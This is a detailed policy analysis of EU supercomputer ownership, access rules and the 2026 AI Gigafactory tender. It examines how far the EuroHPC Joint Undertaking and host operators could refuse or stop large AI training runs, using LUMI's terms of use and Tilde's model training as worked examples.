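Termination would not stop the computer because, unless the parties agree otherwise, it takes effect only when DAEDALUS leaves GRNET's premises. Until then GRNET would still have the machine, the power supply and the passwords. It would have to help move DAEDALUS to a new host and pay the direct costs of termination, including the cost of finding that host. Greece, as co-owner, could object to the move. Dismantling, transporting and reinstalling a supercomputer of this size would probably take months.

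Termination does not change who owns the machine, but the Joint Undertaking's ownership is temporary. Under the template, the machine's value falls evenly to zero over five years, after which the Joint Undertaking must transfer its part to GRNET. The regulation requires this transfer for mid-range machines, whereas for JUPITER it is only one of the Board's options. If GRNET took over early, it would have to pay the remaining value, which after two years would be about €7.6 million for a part that cost €12.68 million. Counting from the summer of 2026, the Joint Undertaking would stop being a co-owner in 2031.

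The contract template ends on 31 December 2028 at the latest, unless both sides agree in writing to extend it. If the signed contract has the same date, its detailed duties to carry out Board decisions would lapse more than two years before the Joint Undertaking gave up its part of the machine. The regulation would still entitle the EU to its share of the computing time. An appeal in a dispute that began in 2027 could easily continue after the contract ended.

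The renewal would also be the Joint Undertaking's best opportunity to ask for better terms, such as a duty to suspend a named project within 24 hours. GRNET would have to agree, and would have reason to ask for something in return.

### IT4LIA and the 2024 ownership rule

The EU has since moved away from co-ownership for machines it buys mainly to train AI. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024), the Joint Undertaking buys these "AI-optimised" supercomputers and is their only owner. As at JUPITER, it pays at most 50% of the cost and gets at most 50% of the access time.

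IT4LIA, an AI Factory in Bologna, is getting a €290 million supercomputer. The Joint Undertaking signed a contract for it with two suppliers, E4 Computer Engineering and Dell, in April 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The Joint Undertaking pays half, and the Italian research ministry co-finances the project. CINECA, a consortium of Italian universities and public bodies, will host and operate the machine.

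| | DAEDALUS | IT4LIA's new machine |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Joint Undertaking and host countries | Joint Undertaking |
| Operator | GRNET | CINECA |
| Cap on the Union's share | 35% | 50% |
| After five years | Joint Undertaking must transfer its part to the host | Board may transfer, sell or scrap the machine, or keep it |

With sole ownership, there is no co-owner to object, and the EU has a larger share of the computing time. But the limits found at JUPITER remain. CINECA's staff will control the accounts, and a developer the EU refuses could still apply to the Italian side.

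The 2024 amendment also restricts access, which could matter more than the change of owner. Only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical AI models, systems and applications" that fit the Union's values are eligible to use AI-optimised machines or older ones upgraded for AI. The article is binding, so the Joint Undertaking could refuse an unsafe project in Bologna without having to argue that safety is among its purposes. DAEDALUS probably falls outside the rule, even though it will power an AI Factory, because the Joint Undertaking bought it as a mid-range machine.

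The amendment does not define "trustworthy", so a rejected developer could dispute the Joint Undertaking's reading of the word. It is also unclear whether the rule binds Italy. The sentence covers access in general, which suggests it applies to every user of the machine. But it is in a paragraph about conditions that the Board sets under the article on the Union's share, so Italy could argue that its own half is exempt.

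## How an AI developer gets computing time at an AI Factory and can lose it

Tilde, the Latvian company that got time on JUPITER through the EU's calls while German start-ups were still waiting, had already trained a language model on LUMI, the Joint Undertaking's supercomputer in Finland. Tilde published enough detail to trace the project from the award of computing time to the end of training, and to estimate what the company would have lost if someone had stopped the training halfway. The award came shortly before the AI Factories existed, but LUMI is now the centre of one.

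### Tilde's training run on LUMI

Tilde won its computing time in June 2024 through the Large AI Grand Challenge, a competition led by the EU-funded project AI-BOOST. Entrants had to submit plans to train from scratch a language model with at least 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to the newsletter Data Phoenix, up to four winners would each get €250,000 and 2 million processor-hours on LUMI or Leonardo in Italy.

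According to Tilde's log (2025), training started nine months later, on 15 March 2025, was half done by 12 May and had finished by 16 July. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that it used 768 AMD MI250X processors, about 6% of those in LUMI, for a total of about 1.5 million processor-hours. The model has 30 billion parameters, covers 34 European languages and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

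Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run used roughly 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, a run of that size would need official approval but would fall below the threshold for a ban.

At 768 processors, 1.5 million hours is 81 days of computing, but the run took about 123. According to the log, the delay came from software fixes and waiting for processors. A grant of hours does not guarantee processors on a particular day, because jobs wait in a queue that the operator manages. CSC, the Finnish computing centre that hosts LUMI, could therefore slow a project considerably by lowering its priority, without cancelling anything.

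Before the first run had finished, Tilde received a further 140,000 processor-hours on LUMI in May 2025 and 1.2 million on JUPITER in June. JUPITER's processors are much faster than LUMI's. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, the JUPITER grant provides about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly five times the original training run and well above the ceiling in the treaty draft. Tilde planned to use it to adapt the model for tasks such as searching company documents.

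### The routes open in 2026

Most developers apply through standing calls instead of competitions. The Joint Undertaking added routes to its access policy in April 2025, according to EuroCC's *EuroHPC JU big announcement for Europe's AI ecosystem* (2025). The table below lists the calls with figures from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

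| Route | Intended users | Computing time | Length of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies and newcomers from industry | 5,000 processor-hours | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small companies with supercomputing experience | 10,000 to 50,000 processor-hours | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 50,000 to 2.4 million processor-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | About 2 weeks after a deadline |
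| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies and companies in EU-funded projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month after a deadline |
| Regular | Research projects of any kind | 20,000 to 1.8 million node-hours | 12 months | 4 months after a deadline |
| Extreme Scale | Research projects with exceptional needs | 100,000 to 3 million node-hours | 12 months | 6 months after a deadline |

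A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer. In the AI sections of LUMI, Leonardo and JUPITER, each node has four AI processors, so the largest AI for Science grant comes to 360,000 processor-hours. The top figures for Regular and Extreme Scale probably apply to nodes without AI processors. For JUPITER, IT4Innovations gives a maximum of 220,000 node-hours per project, or 880,000 processor-hours. Two other routes, Benchmark and Development, provide up to 4,500 node-hours for testing and preparing software.

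Time awarded through any of these calls is free, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. The three industrial routes accept only applicants from industry. For the older machines, applicants can come from 44 countries and territories, including the United Kingdom, Israel and Türkiye but not the United States or China. Eligibility depends on where the applicant is established or located, so a European subsidiary of an American company could qualify. Up to 30% of the Union's share is reserved for industrial innovation, according to slides published by the ADR Association (2025). On JUPITER that is more than 31 million processor-hours a year.

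On processors like JUPITER's, a Fast Lane grant is enough for a run of 7 × 10²² FLOP, which would need approval under the treaty draft. The largest industrial grant, under Large Scale access, allows about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7 million processor-hours, or three grants of that size, so a developer working at that scale would probably have to justify its work to the Joint Undertaking more than once.

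### What the reviewers look at

Reviewers barely consider a model's purpose on the two fastest access routes, Playground and Fast Lane. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes a first-come, first-served procedure in which staff check only whether the applicant is eligible and whether the project can run on the machine. Applicants briefly explain their project's relevance but do not compete with one another. Fast Lane access also depends only on technical feasibility.

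Large Scale applications get a fuller review. The AI Factories' Industrial Innovation Group selects them, according to EU Space's *High-Performance Computing* (2026), and IT4Innovations lists the group's two criteria as innovation and impact. Winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, an EU fund for start-ups, skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue. AI specialists and technical experts score AI for Science applications on excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the project plan.

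None of these criteria covers how someone could misuse a finished model. A more capable model may even score higher on impact. The closest thing to a safety test is in EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which promises a focus on "ethical Artificial Intelligence" but does not make ethics one of its three scoring criteria. Reviewers who noticed that a project was dangerous could raise this under impact, but the criteria do not require them to check for danger.

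The 2024 rule on trustworthy and ethical AI would allow a stricter review for AI-optimised machines. One such machine, LUMI-AI, will soon be installed at LUMI's site, and EuroHPC JU published the Board's choice of supplier in August 2026. To apply the word "trustworthy", the Board could add a question about dangerous capabilities to the application form and tell reviewers what to do with the answers.

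Checks after the award are also light. Users agree to acknowledge the computing time in their publications, take part in publicity events and submit a report after the grant ends, when the model has already been built. At LUMI, the head of a project must also report on progress if CSC asks. CSC may open users' files to keep the service secure and working, but its terms do not mention testing any models in those files.

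### Grounds for refusing or ending access

Once a developer has a grant, it also has to accept the rules of the centre that operates the machine. The terms of use that LUMI (2026) adopted in February apply to users on both the EU's and the national shares. Together with the Joint Undertaking's calls, they provide these grounds for refusing or ending access:

| Ground | Who acts | Notice |
|---|---|---|
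| The applicant is ineligible, the project is technically unsuitable or its score is too low | Joint Undertaking | Refusal comes before access starts |
| CSC rejects an application for a user account, for which the terms list no grounds | CSC | None |
| The project uses too little of its time in the first six months | CSC, under a Joint Undertaking decision | At least one month |
| The project or account reaches its end date | CSC | Advance notice of no fixed length |
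| The original purpose is no longer valid, or the user leaves the organisation | CSC, or the head of the project after a change of employer | None specified |
| Someone uses the service without authorisation, or CSC has good reason to suspect a breach of the terms | CSC | None |
| The user does not accept new terms | CSC | At least two weeks |
| CSC changes or closes a service | CSC | None specified |

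AI safety and dangerous capabilities are not among them. The most common reason for taking time back is probably that nobody is using it. Under the cut-off policy of LUMI (2026), a Regular or Extreme Scale project that has used 40% or less of its time after six months keeps only 60% of the original grant. Industrial projects are exempt. A scientific project with 2 million hours that started as slowly as Tilde would have kept 1.2 million, which is less than Tilde's training run needed.

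The rule against breaching the terms is the most useful one for stopping a project quickly, because CSC can suspend an account without notice on a justified suspicion of a breach. Breaches include sharing passwords, bypassing security controls, breaking any applicable law and using the machine for an unapproved purpose. If a company with a grant for a translation model started training a model to write malicious software, CSC could suspend its account the same day. But CSC would have no obvious breach to rely on if the company had accurately described a powerful general-purpose model in its application and trained exactly that.

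CINECA, which operates Leonardo and will operate IT4LIA's new machine, comes closer to a rule about AI. Its access policy prohibits any use "not allowed by the EU AI act" (CINECA, 2024). CINECA sends the user written notice of an infringement and may withdraw access if the infringement continues or is serious enough. It can also suspend a user to protect the system's security. However, the AI Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the market or into service. It bans certain uses, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, but it does not ban training a very capable model.

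CSC has a more developed procedure for export controls. The annex on export restrictions from LUMI (2026) treats the supercomputer's services as dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and warns that results can be dual-use too. Users must obey Finnish and EU rules, and also American restrictions, because CSC accepted those in its contracts with US suppliers. If CSC suspects a violation, it must tell Finland's foreign ministry, and also the police if it suspects a crime. CSC may choose whether to tell the body that awarded the computing time, so the Joint Undertaking could learn of a problem on its own machine only after the Finnish authorities do.

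CSC therefore has a clear reason to act against a user who breaks American export restrictions, but not against one whose model is dangerous though legal. The EU could use the same annex by putting a developer on its sanctions list, but the member states would have to agree unanimously, and sanctions are a poor fit for a European start-up with a risky model.

It would be quicker to add a safety rule to the terms, such as one requiring developers to pause a run when an evaluation finds a dangerous capability, provided CSC were willing. CSC can change the terms on two weeks' notice, and anyone who keeps using LUMI after that has accepted the change. It made a similar change in the spring of 2026, when it told all LUMI users to accept the new terms and the export annex by 12 April or lose access. Two weeks is short compared with Tilde's four-month run, but longer than many runs on a faster machine.

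The terms provide no internal appeal. If CSC cut off a user, the user would have to sue in the District Court of Helsinki under Finnish law, unless their organisation had agreed otherwise. CSC promises no particular level of availability and disclaims liability for losses, so a claim for damages would be difficult. If the Joint Undertaking refused a developer's application, the developer would go to the EU courts instead.

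### Strategic and emergency projects

The Joint Undertaking can also give computing time to projects that have not gone through a call. The Governing Board can grant a small percentage of access time by decision, according to slides from ENCCS (2021), Sweden's competence centre for supercomputing. The best-documented beneficiary is Destination Earth, an EU project building a detailed digital replica of the planet to simulate natural processes and human activity.

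EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) records each step of a renewal. On 1 October 2024, Destination Earth asked for computing time. The Executive Director assessed whether the request was relevant, the Commission confirmed that the project was strategic, the Director checked the technical side, and the Board approved the result on 27 November. The process took eight weeks for a project that already had time on four of the five machines it requested.

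The Board gave Destination Earth 5% of the Joint Undertaking's time on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5, MeluXina and JUPITER, half of what the regulation allows for strategic projects. The ceiling is therefore 10% of the Union's share, or about 5% of JUPITER's total computing time. Destination Earth may use the other half until another strategic project needs it. If the Commission tried to crowd out an AI developer by sponsoring a new strategic project, Destination Earth would probably lose time first. The Board also asked the computing centres to minimise the effect on other users. EuroHPC JU published a further renewal, for 2027 and 2028, in October 2026.

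The Covid-19 pandemic helped make the case for the emergency access that the Executive Director must grant at the Union's request. In the opening paragraphs of the 2021 regulation, the Council of the EU describes how researchers used supercomputers to look for treatments, predict the spread of the virus and plan the distribution of medical supplies.

That work is only a partial precedent, because the Joint Undertaking had no supercomputer in service when the pandemic began. In March 2020 PRACE, a partnership that then allocated time on large national machines, opened a fast-track call for research on the virus. A fast-track call moves urgent projects to the front of the queue, and the operator can often make room by delaying jobs that have not started. The Joint Undertaking does not appear to have taken the bigger step of cancelling a training run in progress for an emergency project.

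### What a halt would have cost Tilde

Suppose the Joint Undertaking had ended Tilde's grant on 12 May 2025, when the model had been trained on half of its data. Tilde would have needed another 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP to finish, or about 125,000 processor-hours on H100s at the speed assumed earlier. Cloud companies were renting H100s for roughly $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, so the rest of the run would have cost $250,000 to $375,000, about as much as the cash part of Tilde's prize. With 768 H100s, Tilde could have finished in a week of computing, compared with the two months that the second half took on LUMI.

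Moving the unfinished model would have been easy. A saved copy ready for further training takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 420 gigabytes for Tilde's model, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in six minutes. Tilde would have had to adapt its software from AMD to NVIDIA processors, but the training framework it used, GPT-NeoX, is open source and runs on both.

CSC would even have had to help the developer recover its files, because LUMI's terms commit CSC to a reasonable effort to provide a copy if a user asks within 90 days of losing an account. The terms make no exception for files that CSC considers dangerous. To stop a developer from taking its model elsewhere, the authorities would need a separate legal power to hold the files, such as a court order or an export ban.

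For a developer with money, then, losing a free grant means losing a subsidy, but it hurts a small company much more. Replacing the largest Large Scale grant would cost $4.8 million to $7.2 million at the same rental prices, and many start-ups could not raise that mid-project. The threat of losing computing time is also likely to make users more willing to answer questions or accept conditions, even if a determined developer could leave.

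A developer refused computing time by EuroHPC might still get time on LUMI through a national share. In May 2025, OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, received 1.5 million processor-hours on LUMI through a Finnish call for applications (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). That is as much as Tilde's entire training run used. The hours came from the national share, so a refusal by EuroHPC would not have blocked them.

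CSC can close this route more easily than the Joint Undertaking can, because its terms cover users on both shares. If CSC suspended a developer for breaking them, the developer could not switch to Finnish hours. A safety rule in CSC's terms would so cover more computing time than the same rule in the Joint Undertaking's access conditions, but it would still apply only at CSC's computing centre.

Once the model is published, even the operator can do little to restrict it. Tilde released the model's weights, the files that contain its trained parameters, under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them. In April 2026 Tilde (2026) announced that it had used LUMI to make the model able to process texts eight times as long. CSC could have refused to host that work, but anyone with enough processors could have done it elsewhere using the public files.

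## What the public buys in the AI Gigafactory tender of 2026

Tilde's model is small by current standards. The Joint Undertaking expects developers to train much larger models in the AI Gigafactories, but it will not own any processors there. The tender it opened on 30 July 2026 is for computing time only, so its ability to withhold computing power depends on how much time it buys and on the terms of the contract.

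### Two lots, each in two phases

The Joint Undertaking and the countries that have promised money are buying jointly through the tender. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide it into one lot for medium-sized gigafactories and another for large ones. Each winning consortium opens part of its site first and expands the site later. The minimum sizes below are in H100-equivalents.

| | Medium (Lot 1) | Large (Lot 2) |
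|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

A medium gigafactory could therefore open at barely more than JUPITER's size.

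Only the phase 1 money is firm, at €1 billion for all seven projects from the EU budget that ends in 2027. The other €4 billion depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034 and, according to EuroHPC JU, on the creation of a successor to the Joint Undertaking. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, contrasted the headline figure of €30 billion with the roughly €1 billion that the EU had committed. The €30 billion matches the sum of €5 billion from the EU, at least as much from the Participating States, and the more than €20 billion in private investment that the Joint Undertaking hopes to attract (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

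A consortium may build as large a site as it likes, but the EU will not pay more than the sums in the table.

### Deadlines and known bidders

All bids were originally due on 12 November. In October the Joint Undertaking moved the deadline to 3 December, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that it did so after receiving no bids. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

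The Joint Undertaking then gave bidders for the medium lot until February. According to its 5 November notice in *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (EuroHPC JU, 2026), governments needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit their money. The Joint Undertaking also discarded every draft and bid already in the system for technical reasons, so early bidders had to submit again.

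The large lot closed on 3 December. The Joint Undertaking's page for the call does not name any bidders, but at least two groups had announced plans:

- **Nordic and Baltic countries.** On 16 November Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton had joined forces. They would spread the computing capacity over sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026).
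- **Portugal.** The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) describes a plan for the port of Sines, steered by the state development bank. Portugal would spend up to €200 million on computing time and EuroHPC would match it. That is the national contribution the large lot requires in phase 1, which suggests that Portugal was aiming for that lot.

Refusing a developer computing time would be harder to coordinate in a project that spans several countries. The EU would buy time at the largest site in each host country, and each government would pay for time at the site on its own territory. In the Nordic-Baltic project, a developer that the Joint Undertaking refused could therefore apply to four governments. If a project had several sites in one country, the EU's refusal would apply only to the largest.

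Before any contract exists, a consortium needs a financial commitment from the government of the country where it wants to build. A government can therefore keep a publicly supported gigafactory off its territory by not committing, though companies could still build a private data centre there. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a preliminary presentation from June, these commitments become binding six weeks before bidding closes. If that rule still applies, governments backing a medium project have until 24 December to commit.

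The Joint Undertaking expects to choose the winners in early 2027. A consortium then has up to 18 months after signing to open its gigafactory. If the first large projects sign in March 2027, they must open by September 2028. A bidder that already has a building with enough power could open sooner, perhaps in 2027.

The framework contract, which sets the general terms for each gigafactory, lasts six and a half years, with up to 18 months of preparation and five years of service. A contract signed in March 2027 would end in September 2033, three months before the Joint Undertaking expires. A medium project that signed in July 2027 or later would still be under contract in 2034, so a successor to the Joint Undertaking would have to take over the public side's rights.

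### From part-ownership to advance purchase

The choice between owning equipment and buying time comes from Article 12b, which the Council of the European Union added to the regulation in January 2026. EuroHPC JU explained both models in answers it published before the call. Under the capital model, the public side pays upfront for part of the computing equipment, such as processors, storage, networking and cooling, but not for the building. Under the "off-take" model, it pays for access time in instalments, usually over five years. In both cases it receives a percentage of the site's computing capacity.

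The EU gradually moved away from paying for equipment. In draft slides from 2025, EuroHPC JU proposed grants of up to 35% of the equipment's cost and mentioned buying access time only as an alternative. Its later answers would have let each consortium choose between the two. The final tender covers only the purchase of access time. As Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains, the private partners must finance the site themselves, but with part of their future income guaranteed.

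This choice makes financial sense. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion and wants to limit the public role to a "strategic anchor customer". The public side starts paying only after the site has passed a technical audit, and it does not end up owning ageing processors.

But the EU also gives up some control with this choice. If it had paid for 17% of the processors, it would have been a part-owner, as it is at DAEDALUS. The Commission might then have been able to claim computing time for emergency projects. The Joint Undertaking could have tried to decide what ran on its own equipment, although the consortium would still have controlled the building and the power supply.

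Under the tender, the consortium buys the equipment, builds the site and runs it. The coordinator, the consortium member that leads the project, must be under EU control but can be a private company. Staff of the coordinator or of the consortium's hosting entity must perform the critical operations from within the EU. The public governance body has approval rights but does not run the site.

The Joint Undertaking would have one right that resembles an owner's. According to EuroHPC JU's June presentation, the consortium cannot transfer the processors elsewhere without the consent of the Joint Undertaking and the participating governments. This right would prevent the owners from dismantling a gigafactory and shipping its processors abroad, but it would not give the Joint Undertaking control over how the processors are used while they stay in place.

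### How many processors the money buys

In phase 1 the EU pays the fixed sum for the lot or 17% of the cost of the project's computing equipment, whichever is lower. The participating governments must pay at least as much. They may pay more for additional time, but the extra money must comply with EU state aid rules.

For a large project, the EU's €200 million would reach the 17% ceiling exactly if the equipment cost

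€200 million ÷ 0.17 ≈ €1.18 billion

If governments matched the EU's contribution, the public side would pay €400 million, or 34% of the equipment cost. If computing time were divided in the same proportion, the public side would receive 13,600 of the minimum 40,000 H100-equivalents, half for the EU and half for the governments. The EU alone could therefore refuse access to 6,800 of these, about a sixth of the site's capacity.

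In a large project's first phase, the public side plans to take 60% of its computing time as access to processors and development tools, and 40% as ready-to-use AI services, such as access to finished models, which are not for training. The 60% share would make about 8,200 processors available for training, half of them from the EU's part. Together they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about five weeks. For medium projects, the split is 50–50. The buyers can change either split by up to 10% in the first contract and more freely later.

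The public share would be smaller at a larger site. If the consortium spent twice as much on equipment, the EU would still pay €200 million, and the whole public side would get 17% of the time instead of 34%. The share could also fall if the next EU budget had no money for phase 2. If the consortium then reached 100,000 H100-equivalents with private money alone, the public's 13,600 would be less than 14% of the site.

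Even if the money is available, the EU may not spend all of it. Its maximum for a large project over both phases is €1 billion, which is 17% of €5.9 billion. The Joint Undertaking's minimum estimate for a whole gigafactory, including its operation, is lower, at €4–5 billion. The EU would reach its maximum only if a consortium built a site well above the minimum size or paid far more for its processors than in the example.

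The public side buys hours at prices that each consortium quotes in its bid, but the calculation also assumes that it gets time in proportion to the cost of the equipment. Using 13,600 processors around the clock for five years takes 596 million processor-hours, so €400 million would be enough only at €0.67 an hour or less. That price is well below the 2025 cloud price of $2 to $3, and it would have to cover electricity, staff, software and the building as well as the processors.

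| Average price per H100-equivalent hour | Processors the public side could use around the clock | Share of a 40,000-processor site |
|---|---|---|
| €0.67 | 13,600 | 34% |
| €1.00 | 9,100 | 23% |
| €2.00 | 4,600 | 11% |

Prices per unit of computing should be lower by 2028, because newer chips do more work for the same money. EuroHPC JU also asks for the large discounts that companies usually give long-term buyers, but ready-to-use AI services are likely to cost more per hour than processors alone. Unless governments pay more than they have to, 34% looks closer to the upper limit than to the most likely result.

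Paying in instalments also reduces the value of what the consortium receives. If investors expect a return of 8% a year, five yearly payments of €40 million, each made at the end of a year of service, are worth about €160 million on the day the site opens. Before the call, EuroHPC JU planned to adjust the instalments for this cost of capital. The tender limits the purchase to 17% of the equipment's cost, so a consortium has a reason to recover the difference through a higher hourly price.

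### Leaving purchased time unused

Suppose a large gigafactory opens in 2028 with 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the public side gets the full 34%, split equally between the EU and the participating governments. If the Commission wants to stop AI training there a year later, the Joint Undertaking can stop allocating the EU's 6,800 processors. But the participating governments can go on allocating their own 6,800, and the other customers keep 26,400, more than JUPITER has.

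If the governments also refused, those other customers could still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 110 days, rather than the 72 days it would take on the whole site. A complete public refusal would therefore delay such a run by a little over five weeks.

The public side would probably have to keep paying for computing time it left unused. The tender specifications from EuroHPC JU provide for regular payments over five years for services "procured and available", and an idle processor is still available. In its June presentation, however, EuroHPC JU described quarterly payments for services the consortium had delivered in that quarter, and it could argue from this wording that it owed nothing for unused hours. The consortium would have the better case, because the tender documents take precedence over the presentation and a guaranteed purchase is meant to give the operator a reliable income.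 The EU would then still owe €10 million a quarter even if it left its time idle.

It is less clear whether the consortium could sell the unused hours to someone else. Under the terms in the June presentation, the public buyers can allocate, resell or sublicense their time, and the presentation includes no right for the consortium to take it back. But in practice, public jobs run on the same set of machines as other customers' jobs, so when a public job ends, the operator can easily run a commercial one on the processors it used.

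The two sides might agree that the consortium could resell unused hours and refund the money. The public side would then not pay for idle time, but the processors would be used again, possibly by the developer whom the Joint Undertaking had just refused. To keep them idle, the Joint Undertaking would need a contractual ban on reuse and would have to pay for the unused hours.

To keep public computing power from one developer, the Joint Undertaking would do better to give the time to another project. It could fill its hours with medical or climate research, leaving the operator no unused hours to sell. It would not need the consortium's consent, as long as the new projects could use the services it had bought.

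The right to resell would also let a government short of money sell its share of the computing time to a company that the Joint Undertaking had turned away, unless the agreement between the public buyers forbids it.

### Large training runs and the best-efforts clause

A year's worth of hours is of little use for training a large model if the operator provides them in small pieces. The tender therefore calls for the consortium to provide a "single, undivided allocation" for exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large foundation model, when the public buyers require it.

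The consortium only has to do so "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible", and the two sides must agree on the arrangements. Suppose a European research project needed 30,000 processors for 60 days, or 43 million processor-hours. That is well within the 119 million that the public side would have each year at a 34% share, but the consortium could reply that commercial customers had already reserved too many processors. It would have to make a real effort to find room, but not break its other contracts.

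The clause therefore does little to help the public buyers crowd out a dangerous commercial run. Without the emergency right that the Commission has at JUPITER, they would have to ask the consortium to move a paying customer, and the consortium could refuse.

Commercial customers of a gigafactory can negotiate firm reservations for thousands of processors, while the public side has only a best-efforts promise for any block larger than its normal share. The largest models may therefore be trained in the commercial part of the site, where the Joint Undertaking controls no computing time that it could withhold.

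### Suspending or ending the contract

The public side orders and pays for computing time through "specific contracts" under the framework contract. It signs the first one together with the framework contract. Further orders in phase 2 depend on new funds and on whether the consortium has met its contractual objectives. The easiest way for the public side to withdraw is not to sign another specific contract. For phase 2, the effect is similar to that of a draft framework contract from EUSPA, the EU's space agency, which states that signing does not oblige the agency to order anything later.

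The prospect of phase 2 gives the Joint Undertaking its best bargaining position. A large consortium could receive up to €800 million from the EU for the expansion, and at least as much from governments. In return, it might accept a duty to pause dangerous training runs. However, EU procurement law restricts major changes to a contract after the award, so the Joint Undertaking would need to include such a duty, or at least the option of adding one, in the original contract. Bidders have to accept the model contract when they bid, and bidders for the large lot have already done so.

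Once a specific contract is in force, the public side needs grounds to suspend or end it. EuroHPC JU's June presentation lists none, though it assigns disputes over termination to the same EU courts as the DAEDALUS template does. In its answers before the call, EuroHPC JU said that a consortium that failed to complete its project would probably face penalties or termination. Another plausible ground is breach of a condition that the tender requires to hold throughout the contract, such as EU control of the coordinator or the exclusion of companies under EU sanctions.

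The Commission's standard framework contract for services is a reasonable guide to the rest. EU bodies often adapt it, and the tender refers to an "Article I.18" in the gigafactory contract, which fits the standard contract's numbering. The standard terms let the buyer suspend a contract while it investigates suspected fraud, irregularities or breaches of obligations. The buyer can terminate for a substantial breach, or for a change of ownership likely to affect the work substantially. It can also end the framework contract if it no longer needs new services, but specific contracts already in force continue. None of these terms covers a dangerous training run by another customer.

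The Joint Undertaking might look for a breach of the consortium's contractual duty to comply with the AI Act, but the Act places most of its duties for powerful models on the companies that develop them. A customer could therefore break the law while the consortium, which only rents out the processors, still complied with its contract.

Even with valid grounds, suspension would stop only the services that the consortium provides to the public buyers, and its other customers could go on training. If the contract were terminated, the Joint Undertaking would no longer be a customer and would have no equipment to remove or move to another host, whereas at DAEDALUS it would still own part of the computer.

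The threat of losing public money might persuade some consortia to cooperate, but phase 1 provides only €80 million a year per large project. The other customers would pay about €155 million a year if they bought all the remaining time at the same low price of €0.67 an hour. A consortium would have little reason to drop a major customer to keep a smaller one, especially if the dropped customer could sue for breach of contract.

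The June presentation includes one duty to limit what customers can do with the chips. If the processors come from the United States, the consortium must take the measures needed to comply with any American restrictions on their use. The presentation describes no similar duty to stop a training run at the Joint Undertaking's request.

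## The public body that can refuse users and owners at a gigafactory

Buying computing time gives the EU and the participating governments little say over the rest of a gigafactory. Their one power over the whole site, including the processors that private customers pay for, is that the consortium needs the public governance body's approval for certain decisions.

### What needs approval in advance

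The Council of the European Union created the body that can refuse users and owners in Article 12b(18) of the regulation as amended in 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), the Commission and each national buyer send one representative, so a gigafactory with a single funding country would have a two-person body.

The consortium needs the body's explicit approval in advance for:

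- access agreements with entities from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security
- substantial changes to the site's legal or financial structure or its control that affect the public side's interests, such as a new ultimate owner, a major refinancing or the removal of critical assets from the EU
- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

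The same article grants these rights without prejudice to "the AI gigafactory Consortium's management and operational autonomy". The consortium therefore decides anything not on the list, and the body cannot choose customers, set prices or tell staff to cancel a job.

The right to approve a change of purpose probably can't be used to stop dangerous training. The Council defines a gigafactory as a facility for developing and running very large AI models, so a frontier training run falls within the site's purpose. Permanently ending training would be more likely to need approval.

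The body's right to refuse owners is stronger than its right to refuse users. If an American cloud company offered to buy the firm that runs a gigafactory, the body could refuse. The tender already requires the coordinator to stay under EU control, and EuroHPC JU's definition of control covers majority ownership, veto rights, board seats, and commercial or financial links that give someone decisive influence. A foreign customer that bought most of a site's computing time might therefore gain control without buying shares, though EuroHPC JU would have to show that the customer had real influence over decisions, not just that it spent a lot. Refusing a new owner keeps the operator within reach of EU law, but it doesn't affect what the site trains under its existing owners.

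### An American developer asks for 20,000 processors

Suppose a large gigafactory opens in 2028 with 40,000 H100-equivalents, and an American cloud company reserves 24,000 of them as an anchor customer. In 2029 an American AI developer asks the cloud company for 20,000 processors for 90 days. At the speed assumed earlier, they could complete a training run of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, six times the AI Act's threshold.

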